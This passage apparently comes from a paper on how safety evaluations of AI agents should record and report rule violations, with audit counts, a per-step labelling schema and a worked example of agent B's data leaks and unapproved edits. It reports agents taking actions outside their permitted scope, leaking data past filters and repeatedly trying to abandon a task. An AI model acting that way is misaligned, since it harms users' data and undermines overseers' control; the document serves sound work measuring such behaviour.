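| An effect outside the permitted scope, or a shortcut that breaks the task's specification | 87 |
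| Safe stops as a separate outcome | 26 |
| Step-by-step trajectories, at least in part | 26 |
| Blocked attempts separately from effective ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Running out of budget separately from failure, at least in part | 20 |
| Every field needed for the full model | 0 |

Of the rest, 79 evaluations grouped episodes that ran out of budget with failures or did not mention a distinction. Readers cannot tell whether an agent gave up or was still working at the cut-off, so they cannot work out how many episodes were still at risk at each step.

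The evaluations also used 17 units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. The unit was often unclear. When a second reader checked 30 of the evaluations, the two readers agreed on the unit in only half.

The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the zero holds even if every unclear answer is resolved in the evaluations' favour. The closest candidate, a study of 840 trajectories, recorded step limits and blocked attempts but not safe stops. However, the audit sets a high standard, and an evaluator who wants only a per-episode rate at one step budget does not need every field.

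Even careful readers can misread a rate when its denominator is unclear. The 82% of attempted transfers and 41% of completed transfers in Yu, Carroll and Bentley's bank experiment come from separate conditions, but Bouke treats them as measurements from the same runs.

### A record that supports every rate

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by keeping one row per step. For Ms Okafor's change of address, the last three rows would be:

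| Episode | Task | Step | Category | Opportunity | Attempt | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Okafor | 4 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | Okafor | 5 | Unapproved edit | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | Okafor | 6 | Data leak | 1 | 1 | 1 | L4 |

The severity comes from Owiredu-Ashley's scale, where L4 includes effects on an external address. Steps 1 to 3 look like step 4.

A few cases need their own conventions:

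- If two rules apply at one step, each gets a row with the same step number.
- If the agent breaks a rule by staying silent, the row has no step number.
- Rows that belong to the same violation share an identifier, so that readers can merge repeats or count them separately.
- If the judge cannot decide, the entry is "unknown" instead of 0. Kumar and colleagues mark missing information in the same way.

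A second file has one row per episode. It gives the number of steps, the step budget, whether the agent knew the budget, whether it completed the task and how the episode ended. Possible endings include completion, a safe stop, the budget running out and an outside interruption.

Attempts to stop need a separate entry, because a record of only how the episode ended would miss them. In the fourth Anthropic incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. Bouke notes that the model tried to give up seven more times.

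The evaluator can then publish a short table of counts. For agent B, suppose that a filter blocked 15 attempts in addition to the 50 violations that took effect:

| | Data leaks | Unapproved edits | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Attempted violations | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Violations that took effect | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Episodes with at least one effective violation | 18 | 26 | 40 |

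The evaluator would add that B attempted 100 tasks once each, with a budget of 100 steps per episode, and took 5,000 steps in total. B completed 80 tasks, 50 of them without a violation, and gave up on the other 20, 10 of them after a violation. No episode ran out of steps.

A reader can recalculate all of B's earlier rates from these numbers. The reader can also work out that B's micro average is 20% and its macro average 27.5%, that it completed 50% of tasks without a violation, and that the filter stopped 23% of attempts. Four episodes must have contained both kinds of violation, since 18 and 26 add up to 44. To calculate hazards and clustered standard errors, the reader still needs the more detailed files.

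Bouke also recommends one row per attempt, with fields for whether the agent could have completed the task within its permitted scope and whether a monitor intervened. Both fields are worth adding. But the format does not mark opportunities at which the agent behaved safely, and it has only one field for what happens after the first violation, so readers could not use it to calculate a per-opportunity rate or count repeated violations.

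Qi and colleagues recommend logging the versions of the model, prompt and tools, which readers need to judge whether a test matches their own system. Demirkiran and Ernstberger advise reporting results in the unit of the claim. A table of counts goes further because it lets readers choose a unit that the evaluator did not anticipate.

Labelling takes the most time. Software can fill in the episode, task and step number, but someone has to write the rules for recognising opportunities and check the results. At one minute per step, reading all 5,000 of B's steps would take about 83 hours. If software could reliably find the 250 opportunities, checking only those would take about four hours, though the evaluator should also sample other steps to see what the software missed.

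Publishing full trajectories is also risky because they can contain private data or instructions for an attack, and future models may train on them, which would spoil the test. The rows of labels avoid most of these risks because they leave out the text of the actions. For evaluators who cannot release trajectories, Bouke suggests publishing at least the number of events at each step. The short table takes even less work, because an evaluator who has calculated several rates already has most of its counts.
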